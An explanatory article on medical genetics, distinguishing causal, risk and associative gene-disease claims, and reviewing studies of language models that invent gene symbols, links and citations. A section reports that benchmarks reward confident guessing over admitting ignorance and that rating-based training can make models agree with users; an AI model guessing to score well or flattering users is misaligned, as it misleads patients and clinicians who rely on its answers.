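# Checking what specialised language models say about medical genetics against curated databases

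## Genes, diseases and the language models that answer questions about them

Medical genetics is the branch of medicine that studies how differences in people's DNA contribute to disease. Many of its questions sound like matters of simple fact, such as which gene causes a disease, how the disease passes from parent to child, or what a test result means. Language models, computer programs trained on very large collections of text to generate more of it, will answer all of these questions, but some of their answers are wrong and read as fluently as the correct ones. A reader who has to rely on an answer can compare it with a database such as OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man), a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders, or DisGeNET, which gathers gene-disease links from many sources. Making that comparison requires a little knowledge of genetics and a rough understanding of how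 a language model produces an answer.

### The genetics, by way of Alzheimer's disease

A gene is a stretch of DNA, usually one that carries the instructions for making a protein. People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) gives each human gene an official short name, such as APP, called its approved symbol. A gene's DNA differs slightly from person to person, and geneticists call each difference a variant or, in older usage, a mutation. Many variants have no noticeable effect. A phenotype is any observable or measurable trait, from eye colour to a disease, though database curators often use the word to mean just "disease".

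Alzheimer's disease is a useful example because its genetics takes more than one form. The phenotype is a gradual loss of memory, judgement and the ability to function, usually after the age of 65. In some families it starts between a person's thirties and mid-sixties. Variants in any of three genes, APP, PSEN1 or PSEN2, can cause this early familial form, according to *Alzheimer's disease* on MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site. These variants lead the brain to produce large amounts of amyloid beta, a toxic protein fragment that can form the clumps characteristic of the disease. A single inherited mutation causes less than 5% of all Alzheimer's cases, according to *Familial Alzheimer’s Disease* from the University of California, San Francisco.

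The familial form is a single-gene disease (also "monogenic" or "Mendelian"), since a change in one gene is enough to cause it. Single-gene diseases follow recognisable inheritance patterns. Familial Alzheimer's is autosomal dominant, so one altered copy of the gene is enough, and each child of a parent who carries the variant has a 50% chance of inheriting it. In a recessive disease both copies must be altered, so two healthy parents can have an affected child. X-linked diseases involve a gene on the X chromosome, so they often affect men and women differently. Not everyone with the relevant variant becomes ill. Geneticists call the likelihood that a carrier will show signs of the disease its penetrance.

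Most Alzheimer's, however, is the late-onset form, which does not clearly run in families and has an uncertain inheritance pattern. It is a complex disease. *Complex Disease*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), defines this as a disease in which many genes and variants contribute alongside significant influences from the physical and social environment. The best-known contributor is the gene APOE, which has three common versions, e2, e3 and e4. People with e4 develop Alzheimer's more often than people without it.

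The question "which gene causes Alzheimer's disease?" applies only to a small minority of patients, for whom there are three good answers. In other patients, no single gene causes the disease.

### What "linked to" can mean

"Gene X is linked to disease Y" can mean that variants in X cause Y, that they raise the risk of Y, or only that X is statistically or biologically associated with Y. The literature on Alzheimer's contains all three claims, often in much the same words.

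"Variants in PSEN1 cause Alzheimer's disease" is a causal claim. It means that some variants in PSEN1, not necessarily all, are harmful, and that a person who inherits a harmful one will very probably develop the disease. The Alzheimer's Association, a US charity, calls genes of this kind deterministic.

According to MedlinePlus, people who carry the APOE e4 variant inherit an increased risk of Alzheimer's disease, not the disease itself. Many carriers never develop it, and many people who develop it are not carriers. The size of the increase depends on the comparison group. *Clinical Significance of APOE4 Genotyping*, a 2025 review, gives the usual estimate of two to four times the risk for people with one copy of e4. Williams, Heikkinen and colleagues (2026), in *The proportion of Alzheimer’s disease attributable to apolipoprotein E*, report 8.4 times the risk for people with one e3 and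 one e4 in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The two figures are compatible. Researchers normally compare e4 carriers with people who have two copies of e3, the most common combination, but Williams and colleagues compared them with people who have two copies of e2, a rare combination with the lowest risk. People with two copies of e3 had 2.2 times the risk of that e2 group. Dividing 8.4 by 2.2 gives a risk about 3.8 times that of people with two copies of e3, which is within the usual range. A statement that a gene "increases risk eightfold" is therefore incomplete without the comparison group.

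Association is the weakest of the claims and by far the most common. Researchers find most statistical associations through genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at millions of positions to find variants that are more frequent in one group. *Consensus meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies for Alzheimer’s disease and related dementias* (Bellenguez, Castillo Morales and colleagues, 2026), the largest consortium study of this kind for dementia, compared 128,681 cases with 849,833 controls and found 91 places in the genome associated with the risk of Alzheimer's or a related dementia. Researchers label each place with a nearby gene, or with two when they cannot choose between them, as with "LILRB1/LILRB4", one of the new places. The cases included 55,960 "proxy" cases, people who had reported a parent or sibling with dementia, so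 an association may not be specific to Alzheimer's. When the researchers left out the proxies and the large biobanks and kept to clinically diagnosed Alzheimer's, 56 of the 91 places still met the statistical threshold. A biological association may be looser still, for example that a gene is unusually active in a cell type involved in the disease.

The same gene can be linked to a disease in more than one way. Variants in APP cause the familial form of Alzheimer's, but APP is also one of the 91 places in the association study, where the signal comes from a different, more common variant with a far smaller effect. Someone who reads that "APP is linked to Alzheimer's" cannot tell which finding the statement is based on.

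The boundary between cause and risk is also less clear than this suggests. Williams and colleagues estimate that between 71.5% and 92.7% of Alzheimer's disease, depending on the dataset, would not occur without the e3 and e4 versions of APOE, and they write that APOE variants "unequivocally cause" the disease. That claim is defensible if "cause" means a contributing cause, as it does in epidemiology. But more than 99% of the UK Biobank participants they studied carried e3 or e4, and only 2% had an Alzheimer's diagnosis by the end of follow-up, when the youngest were about 74. Williams and colleagues stress that their results do not make Alzheimer's a single-gene disease. A language model that answers "APOE causes Alzheimer's" could therefore cite a respectable paper and still badly mislead a patient.

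### Why the difference matters

The causal claim has consequences for a patient that the others lack. A harmful PSEN1 variant means a high chance of dementia in middle age and a 50% chance of passing the variant to each child. A child who inherits e4 has a raised risk of late-onset Alzheimer's but will not necessarily develop it. Tests exist for both kinds of variant, but the Alzheimer's Association advises against routine testing for Alzheimer's risk until a person has had proper counselling. Mayo Clinic's *Alzheimer's genes* notes that results might keep someone from getting disability, long-term care or life insurance.

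Risk variants are also very common. *Elective genomic screening*, a study of people who had their whole genomes sequenced at a medical check-up unit in Spain, looked for risk variants for 15 conditions and found at least one in 89.8% of participants. Someone who read "linked to" as "causes" would wrongly conclude that most of them had a genetic disease.

A laboratory faces this problem earlier, when it decides which genes to test. If it includes a gene because of a statistical association, it will find variants in that gene and have nothing useful to tell the patient about them. This is one reason for the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), founded in 2013, whose expert panels grade the evidence that a gene is involved in a single-gene disease. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommends using those grades to choose the genes on a diagnostic test (Wright, Thaxton and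 colleagues, 2024, *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms*).

The distinction also matters when the laboratory interprets its findings. The College's standard rules for judging whether a variant is harmful apply to single-gene disorders. *Genetic testing and counseling for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, a guide for genetic counsellors, warns against using them for risk variants or variants with low penetrance. Laboratories have handled such variants differently, and a ClinGen working group set out to harmonise their approaches in *Recommendations for risk allele evidence curation, classification, and reporting* (2024). One workable solution is to label the categories separately in the report, as the laboratory in *Physician-directed genetic screening to evaluate personal risk for medically actionable disorders* did with "pathogenic",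 "pathogenic (low penetrance)" and "increased risk allele". Language models seldom include such labels in their answers unless the user asks for them.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run it on existing text, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the weights slightly so that the right token becomes more probable. After enough repetitions, a model that receives "Familial Alzheimer's disease can result from variants in" will give a high probability to the tokens that spell APP or PSEN1.

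*GP-GPT* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model for genetics, also called GP-GPT. Many of the model's training examples are sentences with a gap. In one, the input names the gene SSX2IP but leaves its catalogue number blank, and the required output is the same sentence with the number, 117178, filled in. Lyu and colleagues prepared about 2.5 million pieces of text for this first stage of training. The finished model retains the effect of this text as adjusted weights, not as sentences. These weights make some continuations likelier than others, and the same weights are used for every other fact.

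Another example from the same data teaches the model that body weight is a phenotype related to the gene TPT1P13. A companion example describes the variant behind this link as "intergenic", meaning that it lies between genes. The association is very loose, but the training sentence states it without indicating its strength. A model trained on many such sentences has little information for distinguishing genes that cause a disease from those that are only statistically associated with it.

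A database, by contrast, stores each entry separately under an identifier. A query returns exactly what a curator or a program entered, normally with its sources, or returns nothing if no entry matches. A language model has no equivalent of an empty result. Some continuation is always the most probable, so the model produces something in the form of an answer even when training has left no strong pattern for a particular gene. It can produce "I don't know", but only if its training made those words likely in that situation. Because every weight reflects a great many training texts, nobody can trace an answer from the weights back to the document it came from.

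In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to convert 100 gene identifiers from the Ensembl database, which are long codes of letters and digits, into official gene symbols. GPT-4o was wrong 99% of the time when it worked from its weights alone, but right 99% of the time with web access. The task suits lookup unusually well, because the code contains no hint of the answer and many web pages list the pairs. Web access made almost no difference on questions about individual variants, probably because so many variants are rare and barely documented online. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well recall more of these codes from their weights.

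### Ways of building a model for this field

Developers have taken three routes to a model that can handle genetics.

- They can train one from scratch on biomedical papers, as the makers of BioGPT (which used 15 million articles from the PubMed index) and BioMedLM did.
- They can take a general model and train it further, as Lyu and colleagues did for GP-GPT when they trained Meta's Llama models on text from OMIM, DisGeNET and dbGaP, a US archive of genetic studies.
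- They can leave the general model's weights alone and connect it to databases, as in GeneGPT, where prompts show the model how to query the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) while it works on a question.

BioGPT, BioMedLM and GP-GPT are specialised models, whose biomedical knowledge is stored in their weights. GeneGPT is a connected model, which can base its answers on records it fetches when asked a question, a step known as retrieval. For checking answers, this difference matters more than size or brand, because a connected model can show the user the record it retrieved, while a specialised model working alone can at best name a source from memory, and that source then needs checking too.

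### Which questions a record can settle

People ask these models a fairly small set of questions, and a database record helps with some much more than others.

| Question | Example | What a record can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Which chromosome carries PSEN1? | The whole question: chromosome 14 |
| Inheritance | Is familial Alzheimer's dominant or recessive? | The pattern, for a single-gene disease; usually not for a complex one |
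| Gene for a disease | Which genes cause familial Alzheimer's? | Whether curators have recorded a given link, and on what evidence; not that the list is complete |
| Diseases of a gene | Which diseases do variants in LMNA cause? | Which diseases curators have recorded; not how many there "really" are |
| Meaning of a variant | Is this change in PSEN1 harmful? | What experts concluded, and when |

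A gene's location is easy to check, as are official names and identifiers. These are matters of measurement or convention, so an answer that disagrees with the current record is wrong.

Questions that link genes to diseases are harder, partly because of how people word them. In the benchmark by Shang and colleagues, the standard question is "What are the genes related to" a given disease, and the correct answer is OMIM's list. This works well enough for a single-gene disease. For Alzheimer's, though, a fair reading of "related to" could give three genes, four, or about ninety, and nobody can tell from a record which answer the questioner wanted.

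It is similarly difficult to count the diseases associated with one gene. About 30% of the genes that OMIM connects with single-gene disease have two or more phenotypes there, according to Wright and colleagues, and LMNA had 11 in September 2023. Experts have to decide whether those 11 are separate diseases or different forms of a smaller number of diseases. ClinGen's curators deal with this by always recording a gene and a disease together with an inheritance pattern, and a careful question to a language model should specify all three.

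Database records are least conclusive about what a variant means, because on that question they hold judgements. ClinVar, a public archive, collects these judgements from laboratories and researchers. *Reinterpretation of common pathogenic variants in ClinVar* reviewed 217 variants that ClinVar listed as harmful or probably harmful, with no disagreement among submitters, and downgraded 87 of them (40%) to harmless, probably harmless or uncertain. The review covered only variants that are fairly common in at least one population, which makes them more suspect than most, so the 40% figure does not apply to ClinVar as a whole. Still, a model that repeated any of those 87 entries would have matched ClinVar and been wrong.

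## The kinds of wrong answer and what causes them

Wrong answers about genes can be detected at different stages of a database check. A checker can catch a symbol that belongs to no gene immediately, by searching any gene database. They can catch a real gene attached to the wrong disease only by reading what curators have recorded about the gene. They can never catch a sufficiently vague claim, because no record could contradict it. Computer scientists call plausible false output "hallucination" and usually sort it differently. For example, Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates output that contradicts the user's own text from output that contradicts the outside world. For checking answers against a database, it is more useful to sort errors by the stage at which they can be detected.

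Many of the documented cases in genetics come from two studies of gene prioritisation, which means ranking the genes that might explain a patient's symptoms to decide which a laboratory should examine first. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, tested five general models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2) on 276 patients already diagnosed with single-gene diseases, involving 165 different genes. They gave the models each patient's symptoms, either as standard terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology or as prose from the published case, and asked for 10 or 50 possible genes to test. They also varied the wording of the prompt, but always allowed the reply "not applicable". GPT-4 did best, but its lists of 50 included the right gene for only 17.0% of patients. For patients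 from one journal of case studies, its figure was 29.5%, compared with 55.3% for Phen2Gene, a conventional program that matches symptoms against a database.

Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025), in *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, set an easier task. They gave the model the symptoms and a list of genes to rank, made up of the causal gene and between 4 and 99 random others. With 100 genes to rank and the better of two prompts, GPT-4 placed the causal gene in its top ten in 84.8% of cases from PAVS, a database of Saudi patients. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because random genes are easy to rule out and the patients differ. Still, a model that chooses from a list does not have to produce the gene symbol from its weights, which removes one source of error.

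Both studies tested models that were current in 2023. The error rates they reported are out of date, but the kinds of error are still a good guide to what can go wrong.

### What a checker would see

The most obvious error is a gene that does not exist. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, GPT-3.5 started from OPA1, a real gene, and continued in numerical order to OPA50. All five models invented gene symbols, particularly in the lists of 50. The published accuracy figures barely reflect this, because the scoring program discarded symbols it did not recognise and marked a list down only if fewer than half the requested genes remained. Models also invent diseases. GPT-4 attributed one patient's symptoms to "TOR3A syndrome", a name that Kafkas and colleagues could not find in the literature.

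A real gene tied to the wrong disease is harder to spot. Kafkas and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on 32 families with undiagnosed conditions at a hospital in Riyadh, and experts read its explanations. One patient had short stature, intellectual disability, astigmatism and Legg-Perthes disease, a childhood disorder of the hip. GPT-4 ranked the gene SMPD3 first, and its output included the claim that SMPD3 was associated with Legg-Perthes. The researchers could find no such link, and the gene mainly associated with the disorder is COL2A1. The claim is both an invented link (a gene-disease link that no evidence supports) and a confident error (a false statement with no sign of doubt). SMPD3 was still somewhat plausible, because mice without a working version of the gene are dwarfed, which partly fits the patient. A reader who checked only whether the gene was plausible would have missed the false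 reason given for choosing it.

Some answers give the true link among false ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 included the gene FOXG1 in 29% of its lists of 50 genes, although FOXG1 was not the diagnosis for any patient. Test scores can hide the false links. Shang and colleagues marked answers to their gene-disease questions by the share of OMIM's genes that each answer mentioned, so an answer with the right gene and nine wrong ones would get full marks.

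Models add extra genes to their rankings even when the prompt supplies the complete list. Kafkas and colleagues counted how often a ranking omitted at least one of the prompt's genes and how often it added at least one other. They compared a prompt containing only instructions with a longer one that also gave an example of the required format, described how to reason, and explicitly told the model to include only the user's genes. The cases came from PAVS, ClinVar and GPCards, a curated collection that describes symptoms in free text.

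| Model | Prompt | Cases from | Lists with genes missing | Lists with genes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Instructions only | GPCards | 42.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | With example | GPCards | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | Instructions only | PAVS | 14.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 | With example | PAVS | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4 | Instructions only | ClinVar | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4 | With example | ClinVar | 25.0% | 2.8% |
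| GPT-3.5 | Instructions only | GPCards | 56.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | With example | GPCards | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| Falcon 180B | Instructions only | GPCards | 44.0% | 6.8% |
| Falcon 180B | With example | GPCards | 12.0% | 30.8% |

Omissions were much more common than additions for GPT-4, and they are easier to overlook because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The longer prompt increased the additions in every comparison, even though it included an instruction against them. Kafkas and colleagues conclude that models make fewer such errors when the symptoms are given as standard terms, as they were for PAVS and ClinVar. Their figures for omissions support this only for the shorter prompt. With the longer one, GPT-4 dropped genes more often from the standardised cases than from the free-text ones. Whatever the prompt, a user who asks a model to rank or filter a list should count the items it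 returns.

A model's answer about a location or identifier reads the same whether or not its training supports it, so a reader can't spot an error from the wording. Shang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which chromosome each of 100 single-letter variants lies on, and without web access it was wrong about almost all of them. Picking one of the 24 human chromosomes at random would be right about four times in a hundred, so the model was probably doing little better than chance.

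The best-described examples of invented citations come from outside genetics. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). All three titles were wrong, and the correct year was 2001. In medicine, Kim and colleagues point to earlier work in which ChatGPT attached fabricated references to its answers. A false reference does more harm than a missing one if the reader takes its presence as evidence without looking it up.

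The last kind of wrong answer is a claim that nobody can look up. For another of the Riyadh families, GPT-4 suggested the gene GPR107, with an explanation that it was "not directly linked to the symptoms" but could be involved through a role in glucose metabolism. The explanation also described the gene's protein as a glucose receptor, which could be checked, and the researchers found no evidence for it. The rest can't be verified, since almost any gene "could potentially be involved" in almost anything. The experts gave GPT-4's explanations across the 32 families an average of 3.8 out of 5 for truth, but 2.2 for informativeness and 2.1 for relevance to the patient, so a fact-checker who counted only false statements would have rated them far too highly.

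### Symbols in fragments

The way models handle spelling is a likely explanation for the run from OPA1 to OPA50. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually leaves common words whole and splits rarer strings. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Gene symbols are likely to be split in the same way. If OPA1 becomes "OPA" and "1", the model can follow "OPA" with any number, including numbers that don't correspond to a real gene.

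A model can invent a gene symbol because it builds symbols from fragments, and a request for a long list makes this likely. Many real genes are numbered in series, such as PSEN1 and PSEN2, so a list that counts upwards resembles much of the model's training data. After three or four symbols in order, the next number is the most probable continuation. A prompt that demands 50 genes keeps the list going long after the good candidates have run out. Kim and colleagues suggest the tokeniser as one possible explanation but did not test it. It would also account for invented references, which a model can assemble from real surnames, journal names and years.

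### Too little text about rare diseases

Fragments cannot explain the SMPD3 case, where the gene and the disease were both real. Kalai and colleagues trace errors of that sort to the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Their argument goes through a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and use the probabilities that the model assigns to sort the true from the false. A model that sorts badly must also generate badly:

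error rate ≥ 2 × sorting mistakes − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question and E the number of plausible wrong ones. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary training keeps it small. For the question "which gene causes this disease?", V/E is also tiny, because there are thousands of wrong genes for each right one. If the training text contains nothing useful about a disease, sorting will be wrong half the time, and the formula puts the error rate close to 100%. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

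For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after this first stage is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This share matters mainly as a gauge of how many facts are missing from the text, because when many facts occur only once, many others don't occur at all.

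Kalai and colleagues do not discuss genetics, but identifiers and locations fit their description well, since nothing about a gene predicts its catalogue number. Gene-disease links fit it less well. A link for a very rare disease may rest on one or two case reports, which give a model little text to learn from, but the gene's function offers some clue to the diseases it might cause. That clue can lead a model to the right gene, and it also helps to explain why the wrong answers are so plausible.

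The theory explains wrong citations less well. A published paper is normally listed many times, in reference lists, on personal websites and in indexes, so models ought to reproduce its details reliably. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles, compared with a database. Real training text also contains errors and stops at a certain date, so a model can reproduce a mistake or an outdated fact exactly as the source gave it.

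### Famous genes and their relatives

When there is little text about the correct gene, models draw on text about other genes instead. Kim and colleagues compared how often the models named each gene with its number of Google Scholar results, and found that the models named much-studied genes more often. BRCA1, TP53 and PTEN, which are well known from cancer research, have between 424,000 and 673,000 results each, while TAF1 has 9,950 and DHX30 has 1,010. TAF1 was the correct diagnosis for all 14 patients in one group, but neither GPT model ever named it. GPT-4 never predicted 88 of the 165 correct genes under the most detailed prompt.

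CDKL5 is one exception to the pattern, because it has fewer results than TAF1 but some of the models predicted it very accurately. The prompts may also have contributed to the pull towards BRCA1, because they illustrated the required format with "*ABC1*, *BRAC2*, *BRAC1*", apparently misspelling the names of two breast cancer genes. The researchers noticed that Llama 2, before its training for conversation, always began its lists with the gene from the example. The example would not explain the correlation across the other genes. The bias towards genes that are written about more is unfortunate for patients with rare diseases, since the right answer is often one of the least written about.

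A model can also confuse a gene with its relatives. "TOR3A syndrome" does not exist, but variants in the related gene TOR1A cause torsion dystonia, a movement disorder. GPT-4 also proposed MYH4 for a patient whose symptoms included deafness. Kafkas and colleagues found no connection between MYH4 and deafness, but MYH14 has a well-established one. They saw this kind of error several times and suggest that GPT-4 attributed one gene's disease to another with a similar name and function. The symbols probably share fragments, and the texts about the two genes share much of their vocabulary, so the model ends up using the same weights for both. When a link can't be confirmed, checking other members of the gene's family is worthwhile, because the statement may be true of one of them.

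### Rewards for guessing

None of this would do much damage if models answered "I don't know" when their training text had left them without a good answer. Later stages of training could teach them to do this, and to some extent they do, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Suppose a model's best candidate for a disease gene has a 10% chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, naming the gene scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small the chance of being right. Of ten widely used benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

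Developers use such scores to decide which version of a model to keep. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Many developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Such training can also make a model more likely to agree with its user, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026). Asking a model which genes cause a disease is therefore safer than asking it to confirm that a particular gene does.

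Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Shang and colleagues took a first step towards this in genetics. In their overall ranking of models, they gave −1 for a completely wrong answer and 0 for an admission of ignorance.

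Researchers disagree about whether models could ever stop producing false answers. Cossio presents a proof that every computable language model will hallucinate on some questions, regardless of its design or training. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Cossio's proof allows exactly one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" generally counts as a failure, while Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid reply. Their definition suits a checker better, because a reader who is told "I don't know" will go to the database, while one who is given a false answer may not.

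### Which errors have faded

The clearest improvement is in invented names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, from July 2026, describes a test of 57 models on 200 made-up microbe names, in which the models were explicitly allowed to reply "NA". GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names and the small GPT-5-nano 99.5%. Llama-3.2-3b-instruct, a much smaller model than GPT-5, rejected 8%. Across all the models, about a third of the replies treated a nonexistent species as real. The test didn't cover genes, and recognising a false name is a different task from never producing one. Even so, a list like OPA1 to OPA50 would now be surprising from a leading model, though still to be expected from a small model run on a personal computer.

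Wrong identifiers have been more persistent. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, also from July 2026, tested GPT-5 on assigning official procedure codes to reports of brain operations. The model produced codes that do not exist about as often as it misused real ones (18.8 and 15.6 per 100 reports). Across five versions of the set-up, the total number of these two kinds of error ranged from 2 to 105.

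*SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about genes, including some for which the databases hold no value and the correct reply was "no right answer". Counting every other reply to those questions as an error is slightly harsh, since a fact can be true before any database records it. In preliminary tests, models often invented descriptions of genes with sparse or incomplete records, and in the full evaluation, abilities varied widely between models. Huang and colleagues also observed that models often gave incomplete answers to questions with several correct answers.

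Models also still guess. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The published scores imply that the models answered between 28% and 47% of the questions wrongly when the prompt did not explain how errors would be scored. When the prompt set out marking equivalent to a three-point penalty for a wrong answer, the models declined more often, but all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. Models also still invent citations, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses nonexistent references as its large-scale evidence of hallucination in real use.

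None of these 2026 studies directly counts invented gene-disease links. Two of the likely causes of such links are the scarcity of text about rare diseases and the resemblance between related genes, and a newer model does not change either. A checker should therefore still expect some false links in answers where every gene symbol and disease name is real.

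## How specialised models compare with general ones

A model's biomedical label is a poor guide to how reliable its genetics answers are. Further training on biomedical text has improved models at some tasks and made them worse at others. Moving to a larger or newer general model, or giving a model access to the right records, has usually helped more. There is little evidence on gene-disease links in particular, and most of it concerns models from 2024 or earlier.

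Many of the comparisons are also hard to interpret, because a specialised model usually differs from the general ones in size and age as well as training, and any of these could explain a difference in scores. The clearest comparison is between a specialised model and the general model it was made from. Such pairs exist for GP-GPT (made from Meta's Llama), BioMistral (from Mistral) and MedGemma (from Google's Gemma).

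### Training a model on OMIM and DisGeNET

GP-GPT comes closest to a direct test, because Lyu and colleagues trained it on the databases that a checker would use. They began with 192,064 gene records from the NCBI and added material on the same genes from other databases. OMIM supplied most of the text, as well as 4,401 gene-phenotype pairs, which the team verified against dbGaP. The protein database UniProt supplied 1,286 gene-protein pairs, and DisGeNET supplied passages of evidence for gene-disease links.

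The first stage of training used the 2.5 million fill-in-the-gap texts described earlier. The second used about 547,000 question-and-answer examples. In some, the model must give a protein's function from the function of its gene. In others, it is given a summary of how a disease develops or is inherited, along with the name of a gene or protein, and must label the association between the two "positive" or "negative". The researchers constructed the negative pairs artificially. Like the first-stage texts, this format does not distinguish a gene that causes a disease from one that slightly raises the risk.

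Retraining a large model in full takes a lot of computation, so Lyu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of new ones. Where the original model calculates with a table of weights W, the adapted model calculates with W + BA. The new weights are in B and A, two narrow tables whose product has the same dimensions as W. They amounted to 7.49% of the original number. Lyu and colleagues made three models this way: a small one from Llama 2 (7 billion weights), a base one from Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and a large one from a bigger Llama 3.1 (70 billion).

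For the main test, the researchers drew more than 1,000 gene-disease pairs at random from OMIM. They asked for the gene given the disease and for the disease given the gene, and scored each answer by searching it for the expected name. They reported the results in two columns headed G-P and P-G, but did not state which direction each column covers.

| General model | GP-GPT version | G-P before training | G-P after | P-G before training | P-G after |
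|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Small | 0.267 | 0.285 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.322 | 0.375 | 0.793 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Large | 0.492 | 0.533 | 0.846 | 0.837 |

GPT-4 scored 0.392 in the G-P column, well below the large GP-GPT, but had the highest score in the P-G column, 0.877. According to the paper's abstract, GP-GPT outperforms GPT-4, but this is not true in the P-G column, where the large GP-GPT also scored slightly lower than the Llama model it came from. All ten models tested scored at least 0.785 in that column, perhaps because a long disease name can earn partial credit for matching words, while a gene symbol is either right or wrong.

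In the table's G-P column, training on genetics raised the scores by 0.018, 0.053 and 0.041. Among models without that training, moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion-parameter one raised the score by 0.170, about three times the largest of those gains. With roughly 1,000 questions, sampling error alone gives each score a margin of about 0.03 either way, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. The specialised model BioGPT scored 0.270, about the same as Llama 2 without genetics training.

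Lyu and colleagues call this evaluation "internal validation" because the pairs they tested were implicitly present in GP-GPT's training data. It therefore measures how much of that data the model retained, and can't show how it would do on links missing from the data. Even with this advantage, the large model lost almost half of the possible G-P score, so looking up a link in OMIM is more reliable than asking the model what OMIM contains.

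### When every model says yes

In the second GP-GPT test, each model had to judge from a passage of text whether a gene and a disease were related, answering yes or no. The passages came from the TBGA collection, and the researchers screened them against DisGeNET. Nine of the ten models had an accuracy between 0.302 and 0.314, and GPT-4 had 0.259, whereas random guessing would give about 0.5.

Precision and recall explain these odd figures. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of true relations to which it said yes. Llama 2 7B had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.303, so it said yes to nearly everything. Its scores imply that about 31% of the test pairs were related. Some other models' scores don't fit that share, possibly because they sometimes replied with neither yes nor no. On such a test, a program that always said yes would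 have an accuracy of 0.31, and one that always said no would have 0.69.

The researchers based their conclusion on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The small GP-GPT model had the highest F1 score, 0.473, but a program that always answered yes would score about 0.47. The test therefore gives no good evidence that GP-GPT or any of the other models could distinguish real relations from false ones.

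The set-up also favoured the models that Lyu and colleagues ran on their own machines. They put each question to those models in several wordings and kept the best answer, but gave GPT-4 only one wording because of its cost. Ordinary users could not select the best answer this way, because they don't already know the correct one. The unequal treatment may partly explain GPT-4's low score.

### What GeneTuring measured

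The GeneTuring benchmark of Shang and colleagues, the source of the earlier gene-name example, is much broader. It has 16 modules of 100 questions each, on gene names, genome locations, gene functions and DNA sequences. The researchers collected three answers per question from each of ten set-ups and graded all 48,000 by hand. They recorded whether each response addressed the question, whether it stated that the model could not answer, and how much of it was correct.

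BioGPT and BioMedLM, the two specialised models in the test, finished in the bottom three along with the general model GPT-3.5. They often failed to understand the question. Both have the architecture of GPT-2, a general model from 2019 that continues text and doesn't follow instructions, so Shang and colleagues had to rewrite every question as an unfinished sentence for them. Their poor results are a good reason to avoid these two models, but are weak evidence about biomedical training in general, since a general model of the same age and size might have done no better.

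A more useful comparison is between GPT-3.5 on its own, which was one of the three weakest set-ups, and GeneGPT, which connects a version of the same model to the NCBI's databases. GeneGPT came third, behind SeqSnap, which connects GPT-4o to the NCBI, and GPT-4o with web access. The fuller version of GeneGPT matched DNA sequences to the right human chromosome 91% of the time, while models without such a connection almost always gave a wrong answer or replied that they couldn't do it. Access to records also explains why GPT-4o went from getting 99% of gene-name conversions wrong to getting 99% right, and neither improvement required biomedical training.

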